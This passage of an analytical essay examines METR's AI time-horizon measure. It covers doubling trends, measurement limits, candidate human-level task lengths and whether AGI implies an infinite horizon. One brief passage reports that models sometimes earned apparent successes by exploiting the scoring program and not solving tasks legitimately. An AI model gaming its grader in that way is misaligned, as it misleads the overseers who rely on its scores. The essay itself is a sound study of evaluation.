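| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | 5 | Mid-2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5 | September 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 88.6 days (trend since 2024) | 5 | Early 2027 |

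Changes in the measured level have moved the crossing point much less. The old suite had put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, and the difference moves the crossing point by a month at the slowest of these rates. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That delays the crossing point by about two months on the trend since 2019 and one month on the trend since 2024. The choice between those two trends moves it by a year and a half.

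The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 109 days on the old suite, compared with every 89 days on the new one. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. According to METR's note, Tom Cunningham, who also works there, warned that if the researchers are consistently wrong about how long these tasks take people, they could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

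Kwa and colleagues considered three things that might change how fast time horizons grow. Companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which could keep speeding up growth or give only a one-time gain. Limits on computing power would probably slow growth somewhat. AI systems that do AI research would speed it up, and the team thought this effect would likely become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours.

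There is now some evidence of the last effect. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal work, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The index is not a time horizon and the finding covers only one company, but it weakens the case for treating the long-run average since 2019 as the default.

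### What the tasks leave out

METR needs tasks that a computer can score, which limits what the suite contains. Kwa and colleagues list other ways their tasks differ from ordinary work. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone, a single mistake rarely causes failure, few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and the environment mostly doesn't change until the model acts. The tasks also require much less background knowledge than work in the middle of a larger project.

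Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of people is small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of this objection by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being new to the solver or needing coordination in real time. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. But models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

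This is good evidence against the idea that progress happens only on tidy tasks, at least within the range METR tested. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Automatic scoring causes another problem, because companies can train their models on any task a computer can grade, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. METR acknowledges in its note that this makes it hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overestimate ability in real use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's fast doubling time since 2024 comes from much the same kind of easily checked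 work.

Longer time horizons are also harder to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve colleagues and managers. In its note, METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The suite has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its results can't settle the question.

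### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and others that it mostly fails. By early 2026 the leading models were solving so many of the hardest tasks that METR had few they mostly failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, reported these figures and advised against taking the 12 hours literally. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon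 would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but she now thought this much too conservative.

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly two years at the long-run rate, so errors in the level are no longer negligible. It is also too wide to show which trend the model was following. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives about seven hours on the trend since 2019 and nearly ten on the trend since 2024, and both are inside the interval.

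METR's results page lists a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. That is above the values of about 8 and 13 hours that the two trends give for that month, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. If the 16-hour figure is right, reaching one month would take about 3.4 more doublings, which would last until around January 2027 at the fast rate or January 2028 at the slow one. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and described them as not robust.

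Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not solved them legitimately. A model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring program. The same report put the best public models' 80% horizon at only about an hour and a half, with a much narrower interval than the one for their 50% horizon.

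In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update based on a wider set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but these results suggest that performance depends on the kind of task as well as its length.

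METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money, using an "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement, with the AI cheaper below that point and the human cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and it put the expenditure horizons of six AI models between $0 and $3,300. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this approach can credit partial progress. But the human cost is very uncertain, and a single contest doesn't provide a long trend to extend.

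OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses company records to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Putting the midpoints of these time ranges into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours or more that METR was measuring in the spring, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, faster than METR's trend since 2019.

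The same calculation raises the 80% horizon only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. This may be why Naam, who looked at 80% success, found such slow growth in OpenAI's data. The calculation is rough because it relies on estimated human times and only two ranges of task length. It is especially rough at 80%, where it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in those ranges.

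## What length of task counts as human level

To turn METR's trend line into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide how long a task people can complete. The AI Futures Project considered this question in *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) and found no good answer, because it isn't clear that there is a longest task people can complete.

### Whether people have a horizon

The group observes that human skill does not seem to depend much on task length. A poor programmer fails at both short and long programs, and a good one can write either. Writing a long book does not take genius, since teenagers post fan fiction longer than any of Shakespeare's plays. AI systems, however, do seem to fail more as tasks get longer. When Claude played Pokémon, it spent hours in levels that people finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and repeating what it had already done. The group also cites METR's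 results, in which people usually do better on a hard task if they have more time, while AI scores level off.

Pokémon is the weakest part of this evidence. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the models could barely see what was on the screen, so the game tested their vision as well as their persistence. The levelling-off in METR's tests doesn't have this problem, since most of those tasks involve programming.

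If people's success doesn't depend on task length, METR's method can't give them a usable time horizon, which is the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. A programmer who succeeds at 90% of tasks of every length never drops to 50%, and one who succeeds at 10% never reaches it. In METR's curve, the steepness β approaches zero, and the fitted horizon goes to infinity for the first programmer and to zero for the second.

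Real people are less steady than that, because they lose interest, fall ill or run out of money. Many doctoral students never finish. In METR's own experiments, people also failed more often at long tasks, though the AI Futures Project attributes this to testers giving up on artificial work for limited pay. A safer claim is that human success falls slowly as tasks get longer, but the horizon is still very hard to estimate. Suppose someone completes 90% of one-day tasks and 75% of tasks that take a working year of 250 days. On METR's curve, that person's 50% horizon is 250 years. If the second figure is 80%, the horizon is more than 12,000 years.

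The group attributes the difference between people and machines to training. Like Ngo, it points out that long tasks take a long time to practise. Playing a ten-hour video game a billion times, for example, would take ten billion hours. People learn from far fewer examples, and they have also inherited the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, during which their ancestors had to find mates and avoid predators.

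People also divide long projects into stages. The group's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over about twenty years by programming a website, then raising money, then hiring staff, perhaps with a vague idea of where it was going. He needed many skills and the ability to learn new ones and choose among them, but he didn't need a twenty-year plan, and he may never have planned nearly that far ahead. The length of the longest human projects is therefore poor evidence of how far ahead people can plan, and it doesn't show the limits of human ability.

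### The AI Futures Project's guess of a few months

The AI Futures Project considered setting the threshold at a human lifespan, about 80 years, or at infinity, but thought neither was very principled. It pointed out that immortal people could make plans lasting centuries. So it asked forecasters and specialists to estimate the threshold for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that programs at least as well as the best humans, which is a narrower milestone than AGI. Most guesses were in the range of months. The group expected that at horizons of a few months AI would be roughly level with human programmers, ahead at some things and behind at others.

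The individual answers show how loose this estimate was. One expert's central figure was six weeks, with an 80% confidence interval from 16 hours to two work-years (4,000 hours). The top of that range is 250 times the bottom, or eight doublings. AI systems would take 4.3 years to cross it at METR's doubling time since 2019 (196.5 days), or 1.9 years at the doubling time since 2024 (88.6 days).

Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, gave a range that reached 1,200 years. He thought AI systems would need a real-life horizon of a few months, but he was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real life, and he allowed that a system might have to reach a horizon of 1,200 years on them before it could do a few months of actual work. If these are working years of 2,000 hours, it takes about 12 doublings to get from three months to 1,200 years. Because the threshold has to be on METR's scale,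 a forecaster could know exactly how long human tasks are and still make a forecast that is off by years.

### A month or 200 hours

METR chose its one-month threshold because of what a system with that horizon might be able to do. As an estimate of human level, one month is too low, because people regularly finish projects that take longer.

The LessWrong user james oofou reached a similar number for a different reason, arguing that research tasks at the leading AI companies rarely take more than 200 working hours. He started from a horizon of 180 minutes and assumed it would double every three months. Reaching about 200 hours would then take six doublings, or 18 months, so he expected AI to match these researchers by early 2027.

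His reason is better suited to setting a threshold, because it concerns the longest task in a particular job rather than the longest task that people can do. A system that replaces AI researchers doesn't have to write a twenty-volume history. But he gives no data for the 200 hours, and a researcher's job is more than a series of separate tasks. Someone has to decide what to try next, often based on results from several years earlier. If that decision is part of the job, the longest task in it may be the whole research programme.

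Getting one paper accepted doesn't establish that an AI has a 50% time horizon of a month, which means succeeding at about half of a varied set of month-long tasks. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post wondered whether AI had already reached this level, suggesting that it might count as working effectively over weeks or a month when a system from the company Sakana generated a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

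### A PhD or five years

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post, says that AGI should be able to do any intellectual task a human can. It argues that important new ideas tend to take at least a month, and possibly as long as a PhD thesis, so METR's trend points to human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040.

The thesis alone doesn't explain a date as late as 2040. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, which is 5.9 doublings more than METR's month. At seven months per doubling, that adds less than three and a half years. The post quotes METR's range as late 2028 to early 2031, so the new range would be roughly 2032 to mid-2034. The writer added in 2026 that the post now looked wrong, but didn't say whether the problem was the threshold or something else.

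A doctorate is also a poor fit for METR's scale. Much of the time goes into learning a field, whereas METR times people who already have the relevant skills. Many theses consist of several papers, written under a supervisor who suggests problems and catches mistakes. Requiring new ideas is also a demanding standard. A commenter on the post pointed out that very few people ever produce a truly novel insight at the edge of human knowledge, so a system could fail to produce one and still do most intellectual work as well as skilled humans.

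A reader of the AI Futures Project's post suggested a similar length, five years, as a practical limit, since political terms, degree programmes and the development of a new car all take about that long. The reader also offered an evolutionary reason, admittedly pulled "out of nowhere": five years is a little longer than the gap between hunter-gatherers' children, and having a child was probably the longest project anyone undertook in the distant past.

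These examples mostly show how long institutions wait before they check on people or replace them. Countries limit political terms so that voters can remove a bad leader, whether or not the leader could have carried out a ten-year plan. A car takes years to develop because thousands of people work on it and factories have to retool. No single engineer works continuously for five years on one indivisible problem. The reader also noted that product cycles run from months for clothes to decades for aircraft. Five years may fairly describe how far ahead organisations like to plan, but METR measures hours of work, and a calendar year has more than four times as many hours as a working year.

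### A career, a lifetime or longer

One candidate for the human-level task length is 80,000 hours, which is a forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year. That is about the most work one person can do, so it suits someone who wants AI to match everything a human can achieve alone. But METR counts only single coherent pieces of work, and most careers are made up of many separate ones, as when a doctor sees patients for forty years.

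A doctor learns from one patient to the next, and for an AI system the hard part of a career may be retaining what it learns. A person who reads and thinks at about 40,000 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models process) would go through 1.2 million in a month and nearly 600 million in forty years. People cope by forgetting most of it and keeping what they use. METR's tasks are self-contained and seldom last more than a day or two, so they barely test the ability to retain what was learned.

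The case for using a lifetime as the threshold is that nobody has ever worked on anything for longer, but lifespan depends on things unrelated to how good people are at their work. The forecast date would therefore move later if people lived longer and earlier if they died younger, even if no person or machine had become any better or worse at anything. For example, if a new drug doubled the human lifespan, AGI would require one more doubling of task length, which would delay the forecast by three to six and a half months.

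Some projects also outlast the people who start them. Suppose a scholar works on a dictionary for 40 years and dies, and three pupils finish it in another 20. The dictionary has taken 60 calendar years and 200,000 hours of labour. The longest chain of work that had to happen in sequence, which is closest to what METR means by length, is 120,000 hours. Any of these figures could be called the length of the task, but all of them compare one AI system with four people. This comparison is unfair to the AI system unless it is also allowed to pass its notes to successors or copies of itself, and then the forecaster has to decide how many copies to allow.

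### Fermat's Last Theorem and the missing failures

Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. METR normally takes a task's length from successful attempts only, so by its rule this is a seven-year task. That length understates the difficulty for mathematicians in general. They had been trying for more than three centuries, and a typical one could have worked on the theorem for life without success. Wiles also depended on decades of work by others.

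A seven-year engineering project that nearly every competent team completes would have the same length on METR's scale as the proof of the theorem. An AI system that failed at the project would be well short of human ability, but one that failed to prove the theorem might not be, since almost every mathematician who ever lived would have failed too.

Leaving out failures does more damage as problems get harder. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of solving a problem in each year of work and stops after forty years. The results depend on how long the problem would take, on average, if the expert could go on for ever:

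| Average time without a limit | Experts who succeed within 40 years | Average time of those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 9 years |
| 100 years | 33% | 19 years |
| 1,000 years | 4% | 20 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.4% | 20 years |

Between the second row and the last, the problem becomes a hundred times harder, but the measured length hardly changes. (METR's geometric mean would give about 13 to 15 years in these rows.) A lifespan therefore limits the task lengths anyone can observe, but not what people could do with more time. For problems like these, a forty-year threshold would be higher than any length METR could measure, however hard the problems were.

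METR left out failed attempts because its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It acknowledges that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for failed attempts. This raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling, and changed the doubling time by less than 10%. These results are for tasks that take hours and can't be extrapolated to tasks that take years, where failures may greatly outnumber successes. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that stronger testers were given the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

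A long horizon is therefore more impressive than it sounds. An AI system with a 50% horizon of ten years would solve half the problems that took successful people ten years. Fewer than half of the people who attempted those problems may well have solved them, so the system might already be better than human experts, even though its horizon was much shorter than a career.

### A graduate with a thousand years

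One way to remove the effect of lifespan is to imagine people who never die. Suppose an immortal computer science graduate, with internet access but no help from other people or from AI, needs a thousand years for some task. An AI system that could usually do such tasks isn't necessarily superintelligent, because a time horizon measures only how long the human takes, not how long the AI takes. The system would be vastly more capable than the graduate if it needed a week, but no more capable if it also needed a thousand years.

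A very long threshold is therefore less absurd than it looks. But a forecaster who defends it by allowing the machine a thousand years for the task can't also expect its thousand-year horizon to speed up AI research next year.

A thousand working years is 18.5 doublings above the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The trend would reach that length in late 2035 at the slower rate and in spring 2030 at the faster one. METR couldn't measure how long such a task takes a human, because no human has ever done one.

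### Three years with a manager

The meaning of a long horizon is unclear even when it is much shorter than a lifetime. METR asked whether a system with a three-year horizon would work with a manager's feedback or do the whole job alone. Three years of full-time work is 6,000 hours. If a manager reviews the work every week and corrects its direction, the longest stretch that the person handles alone may be about 40 hours. A system might then need a horizon of only 40 hours, provided it can also make good use of the feedback. The two readings therefore differ by 7.2 doublings, or 3.9 years at the slower rate and about 21 months at the faster one.

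Most people who complete three-year projects do so under a manager, so requiring AI to work without one would demand more than most human professionals ever have to show. But an AI system that does essentially all intellectual work would have to do the manager's job too. METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because nobody has defined which long tasks belong in the test. Solitary programming projects and team projects would both be reasonable choices, and they could produce quite different trends.

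### What the choice costs

The table starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and applies METR's two doubling times to five of the candidates.

| Threshold | Hours | Doublings needed | Date at 196.5 days per doubling | Date at 88.6 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 167 | 5.0 | Mid-2028 | Early 2027 |
| One year of work | 2,000 | 8.6 | Mid-2030 | Late 2027 |
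| Five years of work (a long PhD) | 10,000 | 10.9 | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2028 |
| A forty-year career | 80,000 | 13.9 | Spring 2033 | Spring 2029 |
| 80 years of clock time | 700,800 | 17.0 | Early 2035 | Early 2030 |

Moving the threshold from a month to a lifetime adds about 6.5 years at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one. The lifetime in the last row includes every hour, even sleep. Counting only 2,000 working hours a year for 80 years gives 160,000 hours and brings the date forward by 14 months at the slower rate and six at the faster. The required success rate matters about as much. METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so requiring 80% adds 13 to 17 months at the slower rate, or six to eight at the faster. The AI Futures Project's post extended the 80% horizon from early 2025, with a doubling every seven months, and put lifetime-long tasks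 at around 2040.

The table also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian's reanalysis suggests that this assumption already fails for tasks that take two to 30 minutes, and nobody has data for tasks that take years. The AI Futures Project expects later doublings to be easier, because a system that has learned to manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a hundred-year one.

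Working backwards from a forecast can reveal a threshold that the forecaster hasn't stated. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He thinks METR's graph and similar evidence suggest that AI will cross "human-level performance" near the early end of this range, but he doesn't specify a task length. At the end of 2027, the horizon would be about a year of work at the faster rate and two weeks at the slower one. A threshold of months to a year would fit his view if the faster growth continues.

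### When fast growth makes the choice matter less

METR's main reply to worries about levels is that the trend is steep. When it announced the measure, METR calculated that a tenfold error would shift the arrival of a capability by only about two years. The calculation was about errors in measuring the models and in comparing them with people, but it also applies to a threshold that is ten times too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, which would reduce the shift to one year.

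This answer works well for someone choosing between a month and a year. At the fast rate, the two thresholds are less than eleven months apart, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in an AGI forecast. A government preparing for AGI would do little differently if it expected eleven more months.

It works less well across the whole range of candidates. Faster growth brings the dates closer together, but it shortens every wait by the same proportion. The lifetime threshold takes 3.4 times as long to reach as the one-month threshold at either rate (9.1 years instead of 2.7 at the slower rate, and 4.1 instead of 1.2 at the faster one). Someone planning for the next few years may care more about that ratio than about the number of years between the dates.

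The reply also depends on fast growth lasting until the trend has passed all the disputed thresholds. *METR Time Horizons* itself predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of the companies' computing budgets. If horizons kept doubling every 88.6 days until they reached a month in early 2027, and each doubling took a year after that, the one-month date would stay the same but the lifetime date would move from 2030 to 2039.

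Readers of the AI Futures Project's post disagreed about how likely a slowdown is. One said that technologies normally improve very quickly at first and then level off, and that extending the progress of the 1890s and 1900s would have had cars travelling at Mach 12 by 1930. Another replied that exponential growth often continues for a long time along a known path, as with world GDP. Neither analogy settles how time horizons will grow, but a forecaster who relies on the trend's steepness needs exponential growth to continue for longer if the threshold is higher.

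Growth may also be slower on the work that matters, as Naam argues from OpenAI's records. If horizons on real research tasks doubled only every two years, they would reach a one-month threshold seven years before a one-year threshold and 24 years before a lifetime threshold. If the curve levels off, the choice of threshold could decide whether the forecast gives a date at all. For example, a horizon that stopped growing at ten working years would pass the month, year and PhD thresholds but never reach the career threshold.

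## Whether AGI implies an infinite time horizon

Every proposed threshold for human level so far has been a finite task length. Some forecasters think no finite length is enough, because an AGI could finish any task that people can, however long. If they are right, a straight line on METR's chart never reaches AGI, so the trend would have to curve upwards before AGI arrives.

### The argument

Kwa and colleagues put the argument in an appendix to their paper, and Daniel Kokotajlo made it in comments on METR's results. It has three premises:

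1. An AGI completes every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%.
2. A system that succeeds at least X% of the time at tasks of every length has an infinite X% time horizon.
3. An exponential curve has a finite value on every date.

If AGI ever arrives, time horizons must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point. Kwa and colleagues add that an infinite horizon does not make a system all-powerful.

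Kokotajlo supported the argument with an intuition about AI systems that can do ten-year tasks with almost perfect reliability but can't do 160-year tasks. On an exponential trend, their time horizon would need four more doublings to reach 160 years, which might take another two years. Kokotajlo found this hard to believe, and thought that at some point AI would "jump all the way" to tasks of any length.

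The METR paper nevertheless extended an ordinary exponential. One of its authors told Kokotajlo that a superexponential forecast would have been too speculative for an academic paper, because nobody could tell whether growth should speed up by 10% or by 20% with each doubling.

### How a curve reaches infinity on a definite date

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

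D + rD + r²D + … = D/(1 − r)

which is finite whenever r is less than 1. If the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, r is 0.9 and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Kokotajlo suggested this 10% figure, and a rough calculation that he did with Eli Lifland put AGI in 2028.

The table starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

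| r | One month of work | 80 years of clock time | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 20 months | 68 months | Never |
| 0.95 | 18 months | 46 months | 80 months |
| 0.9 | 16 months | 33 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 19 months | 20 months |

A superexponential curve makes the choice of threshold matter much less. With r at 0.9, the horizon goes from a lifetime to infinity in under seven months, so a forecaster hardly needs to choose between those two thresholds. But the date depends on r. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the wait for an infinite horizon, and raising it to 0.95 doubles the wait.

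The horizon after a time t is h₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−a), where h₀ is the starting horizon, T = D/(1 − r) and a = ln 2 ÷ ln(1/r). If r = 0.5, then a = 1 and the curve is a simple hyperbola. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted their data up to 2025 poorly. This is evidence against very sharp acceleration, but only weak evidence about r = 0.9, which gives a much gentler curve.

Near the end, the formula stops making physical sense. One critic pointed out that the horizon on such a curve eventually grows by 100 orders of magnitude within nanoseconds, and asked how a language model could improve itself in less time than an electron takes to cross a chip. A forecaster can answer that the curve is only an approximation and that AI would pass every useful threshold well before then. This is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on a large finite threshold rather than an infinite horizon.

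A time horizon can also grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. This curve is superexponential but finite on every date, so it would never satisfy the first two premises. The argument needs either a curve that goes to infinity on a definite date or a sudden jump.

### Matching people who also fail

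The first premise combines two standards, being at least as good as human experts and succeeding at some fixed rate. Suppose experts complete 90% of week-long tasks, 60% of year-long tasks and 30% of ten-year tasks. An AI system with the same record is as good as the experts, but its 50% time horizon is between one and ten years. A system that did slightly better at every length would have a slightly longer horizon, which could still be finite.

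When another commenter pressed him, Kokotajlo conceded that the conclusion depends on how the horizon is defined. A human-relative horizon, the length up to which AI outperforms people, becomes infinite by definition once AI is better at every length. METR's horizon instead depends on whether AI can do the tasks at all, and Kokotajlo accepted that such a horizon could grow smoothly for a billion years without ever becoming infinite. The other commenter concluded that, on METR's definition, some unknown finite horizon would match the best humans and count as AGI.

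*AI 2027* acknowledged the same difficulty, noting that METR's human testers did worse on longer tasks and that an AI system with any such decline would have a finite horizon. It argued that extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth, but expressed uncertainty about how much over the range it was forecasting.

Even when a measure goes to infinity, the underlying ability may not have jumped. A commenter on METR's results imagined rating chess programs by how many seconds per move a grandmaster would need to beat the best one. The number would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then become infinite because no amount of thinking time would have been enough. A direct measure of playing strength would show no spike at that point. If time horizons behave the same way, they could rise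 sharply as AI passes human level, even though AI is improving at its usual pace.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple model in which no horizon is ever infinite. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposes that an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

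2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% time horizon. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive atom. A system that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He suggests that this could happen if long tasks consist of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole.

In this model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. METR's exponential trend therefore means that the failure rate halves every few months but never reaches zero. As long as the system has some chance of making a mistake it can't recover from, its success rate will fall below 50% on a long enough task.

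The model also helps with Kokotajlo's puzzle about ten-year and 160-year tasks. A system that succeeds at 99% of ten-year tasks would succeed at 85% of 160-year tasks (0.99 multiplied by itself 16 times). Its 50% horizon would already be about 690 years, with no jump needed. A system that succeeds at only 50% of ten-year tasks would complete about one 160-year task in 65,000. The intuition is therefore persuasive largely because it assumes almost perfect reliability on ten-year tasks, a far stronger condition than the 50% success rate METR usually uses to define a horizon.

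A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that even a godlike superintelligence would be a finite system, so its time horizon might rise from ten years to 10,000 but would always be finite. The reply granted that exponentials are usually much more common than superexponentials, but argued that METR's trend was an exception. In a separate discussion, a member of the group said this kind of objection was their main reason for doubting an infinite horizon, but they still found it "pretty crazy" that an AI at the limits of intelligence would have almost no chance of success at some task length.

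METR's data don't fit a constant failure rate exactly. Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Ord tested his formula on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and he considered the difference from his prediction to be within the noise. A consistent difference across models would mean that success falls more slowly with task length than his formula predicts.

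People's success rate fell even more slowly as tasks got longer. Ord read METR's chart as showing that human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%, perhaps because they were better at correcting mistakes. Ord also noted that the chart combines people of different abilities, which would produce a similar curve even if each person's failure rate were constant.

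Later analyses seemed to show that AI systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts that Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard formula that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. The results implied a falling rate, which persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate.

A falling failure rate makes an infinite horizon possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of ruining a project in its first year, and that chance halves every year after. Its chance of finishing never drops below about 81%, however long the project, so both its 50% and its 80% horizons are infinite. If the chance of ruin stayed at 10% each year, the 50% horizon would be only six and a half years. The failure rate in Hamilton's Weibull curves falls too slowly to produce an infinite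 horizon. On any Weibull curve, the chance of success approaches zero as projects get longer, so the horizon is finite.

Zhao argues that the data don't show a falling failure rate. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task. But nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so its average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a single half-life would predict. It completes 56% of two-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life fitted to the two-hour figure would predict about 10% at eight hours.

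Zhao used METR's repeated runs to separate differences in failure rate between tasks from changes in the rate during a task. If the rate is constant during a task, two runs of the task should both succeed as often as a single run of a task twice as long. If the rate falls as a task goes on, both runs should succeed less often than the single longer run. No model's 95% interval in the main analyses lay entirely on the side of a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's original data, the results suggested a rising rate, as would happen if mistakes compounded.

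The evidence for a rising failure rate is fragile. In METR's newer data, it disappears if the analysis includes only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated. Zhao also has to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at several lengths. The analysis mainly shows that nobody can yet cite a falling failure rate in today's systems as evidence that their time horizons are heading for infinity.

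Flawed tasks could keep the measured horizon finite even for a perfect system. METR gives the example of a test on which broken or unfair tasks cap scores at 98%, so that every model has an estimated 99% horizon of zero. Flaws could also limit horizons at lower success rates if they became common enough in long tasks. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought that an AGI would probably have an infinite horizon on a version of METR's suite without ambiguities or bugs, but would have a finite one on the real suite. A METR researcher replied that METR could change its fitted curve to allow for faulty tasks. Both suggestions are sensible, but they define an infinite horizon by a test that nobody has built.

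### Why the bend is no evidence of an earlier date

Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Its conclusion is that if AGI arrives, the trend must bend first, and that would still be true if the trend never bent and AGI never arrived. Someone already confident that AGI will come can infer that growth will accelerate, but can't then use that acceleration as further evidence for an early date.

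Suppose someone expected AGI when horizons reached one month, which would be in mid-2028 on the slower trend. If the argument convinces them that AGI requires an infinite horizon, they should forecast a later date unless they have separate grounds for expecting faster growth. The argument also doesn't establish when the bend begins, which could be this year or only in the final months before AGI.

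Kokotajlo offered a separate reason for acceleration. He supposed that AI fails at tasks beyond a certain length because it lacks particular skills, and that each tenfold increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the one before. For example, going from one-day to ten-day tasks should require fewer new skills than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks. Suppose an AI lacks ten skills that first matter between one and ten hours, five that first matter between ten and 100 hours, two between 100 and 1,000 hours, and none beyond that. If it learns one skill a month, the three tenfold gains take ten, five and two months, after which task length no longer limits it.

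This reasoning would justify an earlier date if AI learned skills at a steady rate. One commenter doubted that it would, because data for high-level skills are much scarcer and each example takes longer to process. If each of the five skills in the second group took three months to learn, the second tenfold gain would take 15 months, and growth would slow. Another commenter objected that AI may improve at a skill gradually, from half of human ability to two or three times human ability, rather than simply having or lacking it. Kokotajlo agreed that many skills come in degrees but thought this changed little.

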